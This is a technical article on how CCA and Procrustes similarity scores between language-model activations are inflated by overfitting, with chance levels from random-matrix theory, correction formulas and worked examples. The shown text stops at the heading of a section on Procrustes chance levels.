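# Overfitting in CCA and Procrustes comparisons of language-model activations: how to detect, reduce and report it

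## What CCA and Procrustes fit, and why the fitted score is too high

A language model turns each input into a vector of activations at every layer. To test whether two models represent inputs similarly, researchers show both models the same inputs, fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and report how well the map fits. Two standard methods are canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and orthogonal Procrustes alignment. CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each model, whose projections correlate most strongly. Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of activations closest to the other. With both methods, researchers usually fit and score the map on the same inputs. When the activations have many coordinates and there are few inputs, the score is high even for models that have nothing in common.

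Suppose a team runs 500 prompts through two models whose activations have 4,096 coordinates at the chosen layer, applies CCA, and reports an alignment near 1. The team would get the same score if it replaced the second model's activations with random numbers. A Procrustes score for the original activations would be below 1, but overfitting could still account for much of it.

### The two fits

A stimulus is one input, which may be a prompt, a sentence or a single token position. The first model's activations form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $n$ is the number of stimuli and $d$ is the hidden dimension (the number of coordinates in an activation vector). The second model's activations form a matrix $Y$, with the stimuli in the same order. The researcher subtracts each column's mean, so that every column sums to zero. In the example, $X$ and $Y$ are both 500 by 4,096.

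Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ directly would be meaningless, because coordinate 17 of one model has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of the other. Even two training runs of one architecture end up with different coordinate systems if they start from different random weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, illustrates this with two point clouds that look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees. A map has to remove the difference in coordinates before we can compare what remains.

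The fitted map can also be used to transfer concept directions between models. A concept direction is a vector in activation space that represents a concept, such as the difference between two mean activations. Adding it to a model's activations can steer the model's output toward the concept. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) computes concept directions in one model and maps them into another. Procrustes did best among the translation methods it tested, but the directions it translated scored 5.6 points lower than directions computed in the target model itself on the paper's faithfulness measure, averaged across layers.

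CCA looks for a weight vector $w_1$ for the first model and $v_1$ for the second such that the two resulting columns of $n$ numbers, $Xw_1$ and $Yv_1$, correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, each time requiring the new columns to be orthogonal to the earlier ones:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw_i\perp Xw_j,\ \ Yv_i\perp Yv_j\ \text{ for all } j<i .$$

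The values $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$ are the canonical correlations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use two summaries of them, the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation:

$$\bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the number of pairs, which equals $d$ when there are many stimuli. The squared version gives weak correlations less weight, since a $\rho_i$ of 0.3 adds only 0.09 to the sum.

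Procrustes allows far less freedom. It admits only orthogonal matrices $Q$, which rotate or reflect the activations and leave all lengths and angles as they were, and it minimizes the squared distance that remains:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\max_{Q^\top Q=I}\operatorname{tr}(Y^\top XQ).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Only the last term depends on $Q$, and it has a closed-form maximum, which *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) credits to Schönemann. Take the singular value decomposition of the cross-product matrix, $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ holds the non-negative singular values $\sigma_i$ on its diagonal. The trace then equals $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma Z)$ with $Z=U^\top QV$. Since $Z$ is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can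 exceed 1, so the trace is at most $\sum_i\sigma_i$, and it reaches that value when $Z$ is the identity, that is, at $\hat Q=UV^\top$. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, written $\|X^\top Y\|_*$. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives the normalized Procrustes score:

$$s=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}.$$

The Procrustes score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only if $Y$ is a rotated or reflected copy of $X$, up to one overall scale factor. The formula also works when the two models have different hidden dimensions.

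Papers report this quantity in different forms. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) scales both matrices to unit Frobenius norm and reports the squared distance, which lies between 0 and 2 and equals $2-2s$. *Geometric Stability* (2026) defines its Procrustes similarity as one minus a ratio of squared norms, which equals $s$ exactly when the matrices have unit norm. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) converts the arccosine of $s$ to a score between 0 and 1. If that conversion is linear in the angle, an $s$ of 0.90 becomes 0.71, so readers need to know which version each paper used before comparing scores across papers.

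### Whitening, and what each score disregards

CCA is equivalent to whitening the activations and then applying Procrustes. Whitening replaces $X$ with $X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$, whose columns are uncorrelated and have unit length. This shrinks directions in which the activations varied a lot and stretches those in which they barely varied. (If $n\le d$, the inverse does not exist, and any orthonormal basis of the column space takes its place.) Write $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ for the whitened matrices. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, so their mean is $\|Q_X^\top Q_Y\|_*/p$. Because each whitened matrix has $p$ columns of unit length, this is also the Procrustes score of the whitened activations. Klabunde and colleagues describe a family of measures that moves continuously between the two methods as a parameter $\alpha$ goes from 0 (full whitening) to 1 (no whitening).

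The CCA scores stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of either model's activations, even one that stretches only some coordinates a thousandfold. The Procrustes score stays the same only under rotations, reflections, reorderings of the coordinates and a single scale factor for the whole matrix. Centering the activations keeps a constant shift from affecting either method's scores.

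Researchers disagree about whether CCA's broader tolerance is an advantage. The argument for it, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and co-authors, is that a network's next linear layer could undo any invertible transformation, so the transformation doesn't affect what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues point out, however, that gradient descent responds to scale, and that CCA gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their high-variance directions or only in their low-variance ones. They also measured activations in Transformer translation models just after a step that rescales each coordinate. There they found a real alternating pattern across layers using centered kernel alignment, a score that compares inner products between stimuli and fits no map. CCA could not show this pattern because the rescaling does not change its values.

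Whitening contributes to overfitting because it gives a direction with a millionth of the variance as much weight as the direction with the most variance. A language model's activations have many such small directions, and each adds a column that CCA can combine with the others. Procrustes weights directions in proportion to their variance, so chance agreement in the small ones adds little to its score.

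### In-sample, held-out and population scores

"The alignment" between two models can mean any of three scores. The in-sample score is computed on the same stimuli used to fit the map. The held-out score is computed by applying the fitted map, unchanged, to stimuli that were not used to fit it. The population score is what the best possible map would reach with unlimited stimuli from the same distribution, and claims about two models are normally about this score. *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, a mathematical review by Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), distinguishes population canonical correlations, which are fixed properties of two families of random variables, from sample canonical correlations, which describe two particular data matrices.

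For Procrustes, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, write the population score as

$$s^*=\frac{\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{XX}\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}}},$$

with the true covariance matrices $\Sigma$. The usual practice substitutes the sample covariances, which gives back the formula for $s$ above. They show that the traces in the denominator cause no difficulty, since their sample versions have no bias and converge fast. The nuclear norm in the numerator does have a bias, and it points upward. They explain it by the fit itself: with many dimensions and few stimuli, the rotation can be "overfit" to the observations.

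Fitting the rotation can only bias the numerator upward. For any rotation fixed in advance, the sample value of the numerator is correct on average. But the fit picks the rotation with the highest sample value, and the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages.

Optimism is the name for the expected amount by which the in-sample score exceeds the score of the same fitted map on new stimuli. It consists of two gaps:

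$$\text{optimism}=\big(\mathbb E[s_{\text{in}}]-s^*\big)+\big(s^*-\mathbb E[s_{\text{new}}(\hat Q)]\big).$$

The first gap, between the in-sample and population scores, is the inflation just derived. The second, between the population and held-out scores, arises because a rotation fitted to the noise in one sample does worse on new stimuli than the best rotation would. For the numerator of the Procrustes score, neither gap can be negative. The same usually holds for the normalized score and for canonical correlations, but it isn't guaranteed because their denominators also vary from sample to sample. The population score therefore normally lies between the in-sample and held-out scores, and subtracting the whole optimism, which is the sum of the two gaps, from an in-sample score usually gives an estimate below the population score.

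*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests a Procrustes map between two models on held-out words. It uses one vector per word, and a perturbation along that vector steers a model toward the word. The paper fits the map on one set of words, then steers the second model with mapped vectors for words outside that set. No test word shares a stem with a fitting word, so success on "walking" can't come from having fitted the map on "walk".

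### Why the fit succeeds by chance

The smallest case needs three stimuli and two coordinates. Let the first model's centered columns be $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,-2)$. For the second model, take three arbitrary numbers, say 9, 6 and 0. Their mean is 5, so centering turns them into 4, 1 and −5. Now multiply the first column by 1.5, the second by 2.5, and add:

$$1.5\,(1,-1,0)+2.5\,(1,1,-2)=(4,1,-5).$$

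The match is exact and the correlation is 1. It would be 1 for any other three numbers, unless all three were equal, which would leave the correlation undefined. After centering, a column of three numbers has only two free values, because the three must sum to zero, and two independent centered columns can reproduce any two free values. A fourth stimulus can reveal the overfitting. If its centered activations are $(2,0)$, the map predicts $1.5\cdot2+5=8$, regardless of the actual fourth number.

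With $n$ stimuli, a centered column has $n-1$ free values, so $n-1$ independent centered columns are enough to reproduce any other. The 500 prompts of the opening example leave 499 free values, and each model has 4,096 coordinates. If the activation vectors of the 500 prompts are not redundant, CCA finds 499 pairs of directions, all perfectly correlated. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that when representations have full rank and at least as many dimensions as the dataset has examples, any similarity score that is invariant to invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all of them. Code that divides the sum of correlations by $d$ instead of by the number of pairs will print $499/4096\approx0.12$ for this fit, which looks modest but is as uninformative about the two models as the score of 1.

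CCA was originally meant for data with more observations than variables in either view, according to *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017). The tutorial's first worked example has 60 observations, with four variables in one view and three in the other.

A rotation has less freedom in choosing its weights. In the three-stimulus example, it can turn the first model's triangle of points but cannot change the lengths of its sides, so it cannot match the second model exactly. If we pad the second model's activations with a column of zeros so that the two matrices have the same shape, the cross-product of $X$ with the target is $(3,15)$, and the Procrustes score is $\sqrt{234}/\sqrt{8\cdot42}\approx0.83$. That is still high for three arbitrary numbers, and with this $X$, no choice of three unequal numbers would bring the score below 0.5.

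We can see how overfitting scales by comparing the number of free parameters with the number of values to fit. A general linear map from $d$ coordinates to $d$ coordinates has $d^2$ free parameters, and a rotation has $d(d-1)/2$. Both are fitted to $n\times d$ values.

| | Formula | $n=500$, $d=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to fit | $nd$ | 2,048,000 |
| Free parameters, linear map | $d^2$ | 16,777,216 |
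| Free parameters, rotation | $d(d-1)/2$ | 8,386,560 |

The linear map has about eight parameters for every number it fits, and the rotation has about four. This ratio falls to one at $n=d$ for the linear map and at roughly $n=d/2$ (about 2,048 stimuli here) for the rotation. A fit with as many parameters as data points is still badly overfitted, and the inflation in the score shrinks only gradually as $n$ grows further.

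The raw count is also somewhat misleading for the rotation, which generally cannot fit perfectly despite having four parameters per number. Most of those parameters act on directions in which the 500 stimuli do not vary. After centering, the stimuli span 499 dimensions and contain $499\times4{,}096=2{,}043{,}904$ independent numbers, of which a rotation can adjust 1,919,154 independently. The remaining 124,750 are the inner products that fix the lengths and angles of the configuration, which no rotation changes. So when $n$ is well below $d$, as it is here, any evidence in an in-sample Procrustes score comes from a small share of the numbers, about 6% in this example. How high the score gets by chance depends on how similar those lengths and angles already are in the two sets of activations, and therefore on how the variance is spread over the directions.

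*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores, including Procrustes, have a chance baseline that rises with the ratio of dimension to sample count. On a fixed set of stimuli, wider models can therefore look more alike than narrow ones just because they are wider.

### How many stimuli language-model studies have

Studies of concepts rely on curated stimuli, each written or generated to isolate the concept in question. As a result, $n$ is far smaller than the supply of text would allow, ranging from tens to a few thousand, while hidden dimensions are in the thousands.

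*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) is a typical example. It studies five language models with hidden dimensions from 1,600 to 4,096, using 324 stimuli: 18 reasoning concepts, with three instances of each, and every instance in six forms such as English prose, Python code and mathematical notation. The classifiers train on about 54 stimuli per form, with a ridge penalty (a constant that discourages reliance on low-variance directions) to counter what the paper calls "the extreme overfitting risk". The paper also reports canonical correlations above 0.79 for every pair of models. These are computed in a ten-dimensional subspace extracted beforehand, so the risk of overfitting at this step depends on the number of rows in the fit rather than the models' hidden dimensions. Ten dimensions leave little room for chance correlation over all 324 stimuli, but would leave a lot over only the 18 concept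 averages. After centering, those averages span at most 17 dimensions, where two ten-dimensional subspaces must share at least three, so at least three canonical correlations would be exactly 1 even if the models' activations were unrelated.

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher fits a map to concept directions rather than single activations. Averaging 200 prompts per concept makes each direction less noisy, but the fit still has one row per concept.

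Treating every token as a stimulus raises $n$ quickly, but the effective sample count is smaller than the number of rows because tokens from the same sentence are not independent. They share a topic and syntax, and attention mixes information between them, so their activations resemble one another. For their Transformer comparison, Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens from only 3,000 sentences, about 25 per sentence. To estimate the effect roughly, take one coordinate from each of two unrelated models, and suppose that tokens of the same sentence correlate at $r_X$ in the first and $r_Y$ in the second. With $m$ tokens per sentence, the variance of the sample correlation between the two coordinates grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\,r_X r_Y$. If both within-sentence correlations are 0.5, the factor is about 7, and the 75,804 tokens are equivalent to about 10,700 independent ones.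 That is still enough for a hidden dimension of a few hundred, but with 4,096 coordinates it leaves fewer than three effective stimuli per coordinate, compared with more than eighteen rows per coordinate.

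## How much canonical correlation arises by chance

If two models have nothing in common, the canonical correlations between their activations depend almost entirely on the number of stimuli $n$ and the hidden dimension $d$. When $n \le d$, they all equal 1. When $n$ is between $d$ and $2d$, only some equal 1. Beyond $2d$, none has to equal 1, but the largest falls slowly as $n$ grows, and with $d = 4{,}096$ it is still 0.6 at 41,000 stimuli.

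All three results come from the same geometry. After centering, each column of activations is a point in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and each model's columns span a subspace. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so they equal 1 where the subspaces overlap and 0 where they are perpendicular.

### Up to d stimuli: every correlation equals 1

Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with $n$ rows, $p$ columns and rank $n$. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a score $s$ ignores invertible transformations, meaning that $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)$ for every $Z$ and every invertible $A$, then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

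The proof constructs a matrix $A$ that turns $X$ into $Y$. The $n$ rows of $X$ are independent vectors of length $p$. We add $p-n$ rows underneath, chosen as a basis for all the vectors perpendicular to the original rows, to get a square, invertible matrix $X'$. We extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. Then $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and $X'A=Y'$. The top $n$ rows of this equation give $XA=Y$. Since the score is the same for $X$ and $XA$, it is the same for $X$ and $Y$.

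The proof holds for any $Y$ of full rank. If $Z$ also has full rank, we can choose $Y=Z$ and get $s(X,Z)=s(Z,Z)$. The score between two different models then equals the score of one model with itself, which is 1 for CCA.

The theorem requires rank $n$, but centered matrices have rank at most $n-1$. If we describe the centered columns by $n-1$ coordinates instead of $n$, the matrices have $n-1$ rows and rank $n-1$, and the theorem applies whenever $d\ge n-1$. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, CCA therefore gives no information about the models with 4,097 or fewer stimuli.

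The theorem requires invariance in only one argument, so it also covers linear regression from one model's activations to the other's. The share of variance explained does not change under invertible transformations of the predictors, and it is 1 whenever the predictors have rank $n-1$. Projection-weighted CCA, a variant that averages the canonical correlations with weights taken from one model's activations, lacks this invariance, so the theorem does not cover it. Its score is still 1 here, because the correlations it averages all equal 1.

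### Between d and 2d stimuli: some correlations still equal 1

Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share at least a line. Four stimuli and two coordinates per model give exactly this situation, because the centered columns lie in three dimensions. Let the first model's columns be $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$, and the second model's $(1,2,-3,0)$ and $(2,-1,0,-1)$. Then

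$$-5\,(1,-1,0,0)-3\,(0,0,1,-1)=(-5,5,-3,3)=(1,2,-3,0)-3\,(2,-1,0,-1).$$

A linear combination of the first model's coordinates matches one of the second's on all four stimuli, so the top canonical correlation is 1. Different activation values would change the weights, but an exact match would always exist.

In general, subspaces of dimensions $d_X$ and $d_Y$ inside a space of $n-1$ dimensions share at least $d_X+d_Y-(n-1)$ dimensions. Bykhovskaya and Gorin make this count in their review and note that the corresponding correlations are 1 whatever the data. For two models with the same hidden dimension, the number of forced correlations is

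$$2d-(n-1).$$

With $d=4{,}096$ and 6,000 stimuli, 2,193 of the 4,096 canonical correlations equal exactly 1 even for unrelated models. The number falls by one with each added stimulus and reaches zero at 8,193 stimuli.

The other 1,903 correlations do vary with the data. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, say that they could carry information about a true correlation, but that how to extract it is an open question. A researcher who has between $d$ and $2d$ stimuli has no formula for correcting the score.

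### Above 2d stimuli: the Wachter distribution

Once $n$ exceeds $2d$, two unrelated subspaces need not overlap at all, though they still come close to each other in many directions. The average closeness is easy to calculate. Take a unit vector in the first model's subspace and project it onto the second model's. If the two are unrelated, the projection keeps on average a fraction $d_Y/(n-1)$ of the squared length, because the second subspace covers that fraction of the available dimensions. The squared canonical correlations add up to the squared length that a full set of $d_X$ perpendicular unit vectors keeps. Their mean, when $d_X\le d_Y$, is therefore

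$$\mathbb E\big[R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}\big]=\frac{d_Y}{n-1}.$$

For two models of equal dimension $d$ and $n$ stimuli, the mean squared canonical correlation of unrelated activations is thus $d/(n-1)$, or about 0.1 with ten stimuli per coordinate. The formula also holds when $n$ is between $d$ and $2d$. It applies to full-rank activations of any distribution if the stimuli are independent draws, because every pairing of the first model's rows with the second's is then equally likely.

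The largest correlation is much higher than the average, since CCA searches for it. When the activations are independent Gaussian samples, the joint distribution of all the squared correlations is known exactly. Writing $x_i=\rho_i^2$, Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review gives a density that, for equal dimensions and centered data, is proportional to

$$\prod_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)\;\prod_{i=1}^{d}x_i^{-1/2}\,(1-x_i)^{(n-2d-2)/2},\qquad x_1>x_2>\dots>x_d .$$

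The factors $x_i-x_j$ are zero when two values coincide, so nearly equal values are unlikely and the values spread over an interval instead of clustering around their mean. The factor $(1-x_i)$ makes values near 1 unlikely. Its exponent grows with $n$, and when $n$ is only slightly above $2d$, the exponent is too small to prevent the largest values from being close to 1.

With hundreds of dimensions or more, the histogram of the squared correlations hardly varies from one dataset to the next. It follows a curve that the review names after Wachter, who derived it in 1980. Set $a=d_X/(n-1)$ and $b=d_Y/(n-1)$, with $a\le b$ and $a+b<1$. The density and the ends of its range are

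$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(x-\lambda_-)(\lambda_+-x)}}{2\pi a\,x(1-x)},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\Big(\sqrt{b(1-a)}\pm\sqrt{a(1-b)}\Big)^2 .$$

The largest squared correlation converges to the upper edge $\lambda_+$. *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2017) gives the same density and edge. It also shows that subtracting the means reduces the effective sample size by exactly one, so the formulas here use $n-1$.

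Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate the result with a simulation of 500 samples from two independent sets of Gaussian variables, one with 100 dimensions and one with 150. Here $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$, so

$$\lambda_+=\big(\sqrt{0.3\cdot0.8}+\sqrt{0.2\cdot0.7}\big)^2=(0.490+0.374)^2\approx0.747 .$$

The true correlations are all zero, yet the top sample correlation is about $\sqrt{0.747}\approx0.86$ and the mean squared correlation is 0.3. The smallest of the 100 correlations is near 0.12. The histogram from the paper's single simulated dataset closely follows the theoretical curve. The paper warns practitioners that, with many dimensions, squared correlations well above zero are no evidence that two datasets are related.

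Both papers give the scale on which the top squared correlation varies between datasets, which shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$. In the 500-sample example, the top squared correlation averages about 0.735, a little under the edge, and stays below 0.756 in 95% of datasets. With 4,096 dimensions and 41,000 stimuli, the edge is 0.36 and the top value stays below 0.361 in 95% of datasets. At the sizes of language models, the chance level is therefore almost constant from one dataset to the next, if the assumptions hold.

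### Stimulus counts for a hidden dimension of 4,096

When both models have the same hidden dimension, write $c=d/(n-1)$. The lower edge is then 0 and the upper edge simplifies to

$$\lambda_+=4c(1-c).$$

The mean correlation $\bar\rho$, which many papers report in place of the squared version, also has a closed form. Integrating $\sqrt{x}$ against the density gives

$$\bar\rho=\frac{\sin\varphi-\varphi\cos\varphi}{\pi c},\qquad \cos\varphi=1-2c,$$

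and the top correlation is $\sin\varphi$. For small $c$ the mean is close to $0.85\sqrt c$ and the top to $2\sqrt c$. The table applies these formulas to two unrelated models with 4,096 coordinates each.

| Stimuli $n$ | $c=d/(n-1)$ | Correlations forced to 1 | Top correlation | Mean correlation | Mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,097 | 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6,000 | 0.68 | 2,193 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
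| 8,193 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 16,400 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 20,500 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 41,000 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 82,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 410,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Halving the top correlation takes roughly four times as many stimuli. Bringing it below a target $t$ takes about $4d/t^2$ stimuli, or 1.6 million for $t=0.1$. Concept studies use curated sets of a few hundred or a few thousand stimuli, which all fall in the top rows of the table or above them, so a CCA score computed on the full activations is uninformative. These studies can instead run CCA on $k$ principal components per model, with $k$ replacing $d$ in these formulas, under the conditions given in the section on truncation.

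The level of correlation expected by chance depends on the summary reported. At 41,000 stimuli, the same unrelated data give a top correlation of 0.60, a mean correlation of 0.27 and a mean squared correlation of 0.10. A reader who sees "a CCA similarity of 0.3" has to know which summary it is before deciding whether it exceeds chance.

The chance level of the mean squared correlation is $d_Y/(n-1)$, where $d_Y$ is the larger dimension, so any given layer looks more similar to a wide layer than to a narrow one. This may help explain why CCA did poorly in a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset from different random starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. Guessing among the nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time. Mean CCA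 correlation succeeded 1.4% of the time and mean squared correlation 10.6%, while centered kernel alignment reached 99.3%.

If every unit counts as a coordinate, that network's first layers have 16,384 coordinates each and its last has 64. With 50,000 training images, chance alone contributes about 0.33 to any mean squared correlation involving one of the first layers, but only about 0.001 to a comparison of two last layers. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, since an early layer also contains information that later layers discard. But the results of the Transformer experiment in the same paper are consistent with chance playing a part. All the layers in that experiment had equal width, so chance added the same amount to every comparison, and the amount was small because the 75,804 tokens far outnumbered the coordinates. Both CCA summaries identified the corresponding layer between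 85% and 95% of the time.

### When some of the correlation is real

Two language models are never wholly unrelated, so we also need to know what CCA reports when a true correlation exists. Bao and colleagues solve this for Gaussian data in which a small, fixed number of canonical correlations differ from zero. Let $r$ be the square of one true canonical correlation. There is a threshold,

$$r_c=\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(1-a)(1-b)}},$$

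which for equal dimensions is $c/(1-c)$. If $r$ is at or below the threshold, the corresponding sample value converges to the chance edge $\lambda_+$, exactly as it would with no true correlation. It even varies around the edge in the same way when $r$ is clearly below the threshold, so the top sample correlation cannot reveal that a real one is present. If $r$ is above the threshold, the sample value separates from the rest and converges to

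$$\gamma=r\Big(1-a+\frac ar\Big)\Big(1-b+\frac br\Big).$$

For equal dimensions the formula is simpler in terms of the correlations themselves. If the true correlation is $\rho=\sqrt r$, the observed one is

$$\rho_{\text{obs}}=(1-c)\,\rho+\frac c\rho .$$

Suppose there are ten stimuli per coordinate, so that $c=0.1$, and the true squared correlation is 0.5. This is well above the threshold of $0.1/0.9\approx0.11$. The squared sample correlation is $0.5\,(0.9+0.2)^2=0.605$, so a true correlation of 0.71 appears as 0.78.

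Bao and colleagues check the theory on simulated data with 5,000 samples, 500 dimensions on one side and 1,000 on the other. They set four true squared correlations to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16. The threshold is about 0.17 and the chance edge is 0.5. For the three larger correlations, the formula predicts sample values of 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54, and the simulated values center on these over 1,000 repetitions. The fourth correlation is just below the threshold, and its sample value falls at the chance edge, as it would if there were no true correlation.

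The next table gives the observed correlation for several true ones, again with 4,096 coordinates per model.

| True correlation | 16,400 stimuli | 41,000 stimuli | 82,000 stimuli | 410,000 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

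Strong correlations are only slightly inflated, and weak ones can't be distinguished from chance. With 16,400 stimuli, true correlations anywhere from 0 to 0.58 look the same. The observed value is too high in every case. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that for any true correlation below 1, the top sample correlation converges to a larger value.

The formula can also be run backwards to correct an estimate. For equal dimensions, solving the quadratic for $\rho$ gives

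$$\hat\rho=\frac{\rho_{\text{obs}}+\sqrt{\rho_{\text{obs}}^2-4c(1-c)}}{2(1-c)} .$$

The expression under the root is the squared observed correlation minus the chance edge, so no correction exists for a value that does not exceed chance. For the example above, $\rho_{\text{obs}}^2=0.605$ and the edge is 0.36. The formula returns $(0.778+0.495)/1.8\approx0.707$, the true value. The other solution of the quadratic, with a minus sign before the root, is 0.157. Its square is below the threshold, and a correlation that weak could not have produced a value above the edge. When the dimensions differ, the corresponding equation is

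$$(1-a)(1-b)\,r^2-\big(\gamma-a(1-b)-b(1-a)\big)\,r+ab=0,$$

with the squared sample correlation in place of $\gamma$. The product of its two solutions is $r_c^2$, so only one of them can exceed the threshold, and that is the estimate.

The correction is reliable well above the edge, but when the top correlation only just exceeds chance, small errors in the observed value or in $c$ change the corrected value a lot. With $c=0.1$, raising the observed correlation from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the corrected value from 0.873 to 0.886, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the corrected value from 0.33 to 0.40.

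Correcting the score does not make the fitted directions more accurate, which matters to anyone who plans to use them, for example to carry a concept direction from one model to the other. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026) derive the angle between the fitted canonical variable (the projection of the stimuli onto the fitted direction) and the true one. With a true squared correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 coordinates, the angle is about 41 degrees at 16,400 stimuli, 20 degrees at 41,000 and 6 degrees at 410,000. As the true correlation falls toward the threshold, the angle approaches 90 degrees, where the fitted direction is useless. They expect the angle to stay near 90 degrees below the threshold but do not prove it.

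An average over all the correlations is a poor way to detect a single real one. Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out that one true correlation leaves the limiting histogram unchanged, since it moves one value among thousands. If two models shared one perfectly correlated direction out of 4,096, the mean squared correlation at 41,000 stimuli would rise from 0.1000 to about 0.1002.

### How activations violate the assumptions

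These results assume independent Gaussian samples, CCA on all $d$ coordinates, and at most a few true correlations. Language-model activations meet none of these assumptions exactly, but some of the violations have little effect on the results.

The Gaussian assumption appears to matter least. Ma and Yang (2022), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, prove the same threshold, and the same behavior above and below it, for almost any distribution with finite fourth moments. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated 8,000 samples with noise so heavy-tailed that its third moment does not exist. Their theory predicted angles of 25.2 and 28.4 degrees for the fitted variables of the two datasets, and the simulation gave 25.9 and 29.8. In their review, they also compare the weekly returns of 80 cyclical stocks with those of 80 defensive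 ones over ten years. Most of the squared correlations follow the Wachter curve, but a few lie above its edge, and they interpret these as real signals.

Ma and Yang still require that the noise coordinates become independent after some linear change of basis. Activations can violate this assumption even when each coordinate looks well behaved on its own. If some stimuli produce large activation vectors and others small ones, the magnitudes of all the coordinates rise and fall together, and no linear change of basis makes the coordinates independent.

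The chance level does not depend on the covariance of the activations, provided it has full rank. CCA ignores invertible linear transformations, so the chance level is the same when a few directions carry most of the variance, as they do in language models, as when the variance is spread evenly. However, some software truncates the activations by discarding directions with variance below a numerical tolerance, and the number of directions kept then replaces $d$.

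Having many true correlations changes the chance level. The theorems assume that the number of true correlations stays fixed as the dimensions grow, but two language models trained on similar text may well share hundreds of directions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models share 1,000 of their 4,096 dimensions perfectly and are unrelated in the rest. With 41,000 stimuli, the shared part uses up 1,000 of the 40,999 available dimensions and leaves 3,096 unrelated coordinates in a space of 39,999. For these, $c$ is 0.077 and the chance edge for the correlation is 0.53, compared with 0.60 for wholly unrelated models, so the usual edge is too strict. The mean squared correlation is 0.30 when the true value is 0.24, so subtracting the full chance level of 0.10 would overcorrect. Imperfect sharing is harder to analyze, and the inversion formula has no guarantee there. Bykhovskaya and Gorin's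 recipe involves plotting all the squared correlations before correcting anything, to see whether most of them follow the Wachter curve. If they don't, the correction does not apply.

Dependence between stimuli is the most serious problem, because it makes the formulas underestimate the chance level. Bykhovskaya and Gorin can allow samples to depend on one another in the signal or in the noise, but their paper does not cover both at once, and tokens from the same sentence are likely to show both. Suppose a study uses 41,000 tokens, finds a top correlation of 0.78 and compares it with the chance level of 0.60. If those tokens are worth only 20,500 independent stimuli, the chance level is 0.80, which is higher than the correlation the study found. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, the 75,804 tokens of the earlier Transformer example would give a chance level of 0.45 by the raw count and 0.97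 by the rough effective count of 10,700. Neither figure is exact, since the effective count came from a calculation for a single pair of coordinates, but the gap is wide enough to be reason to measure the chance level on the activations themselves by shuffling the pairs, in whole sentences where tokens are the stimuli.

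## How much Procrustes similarity arises by chance

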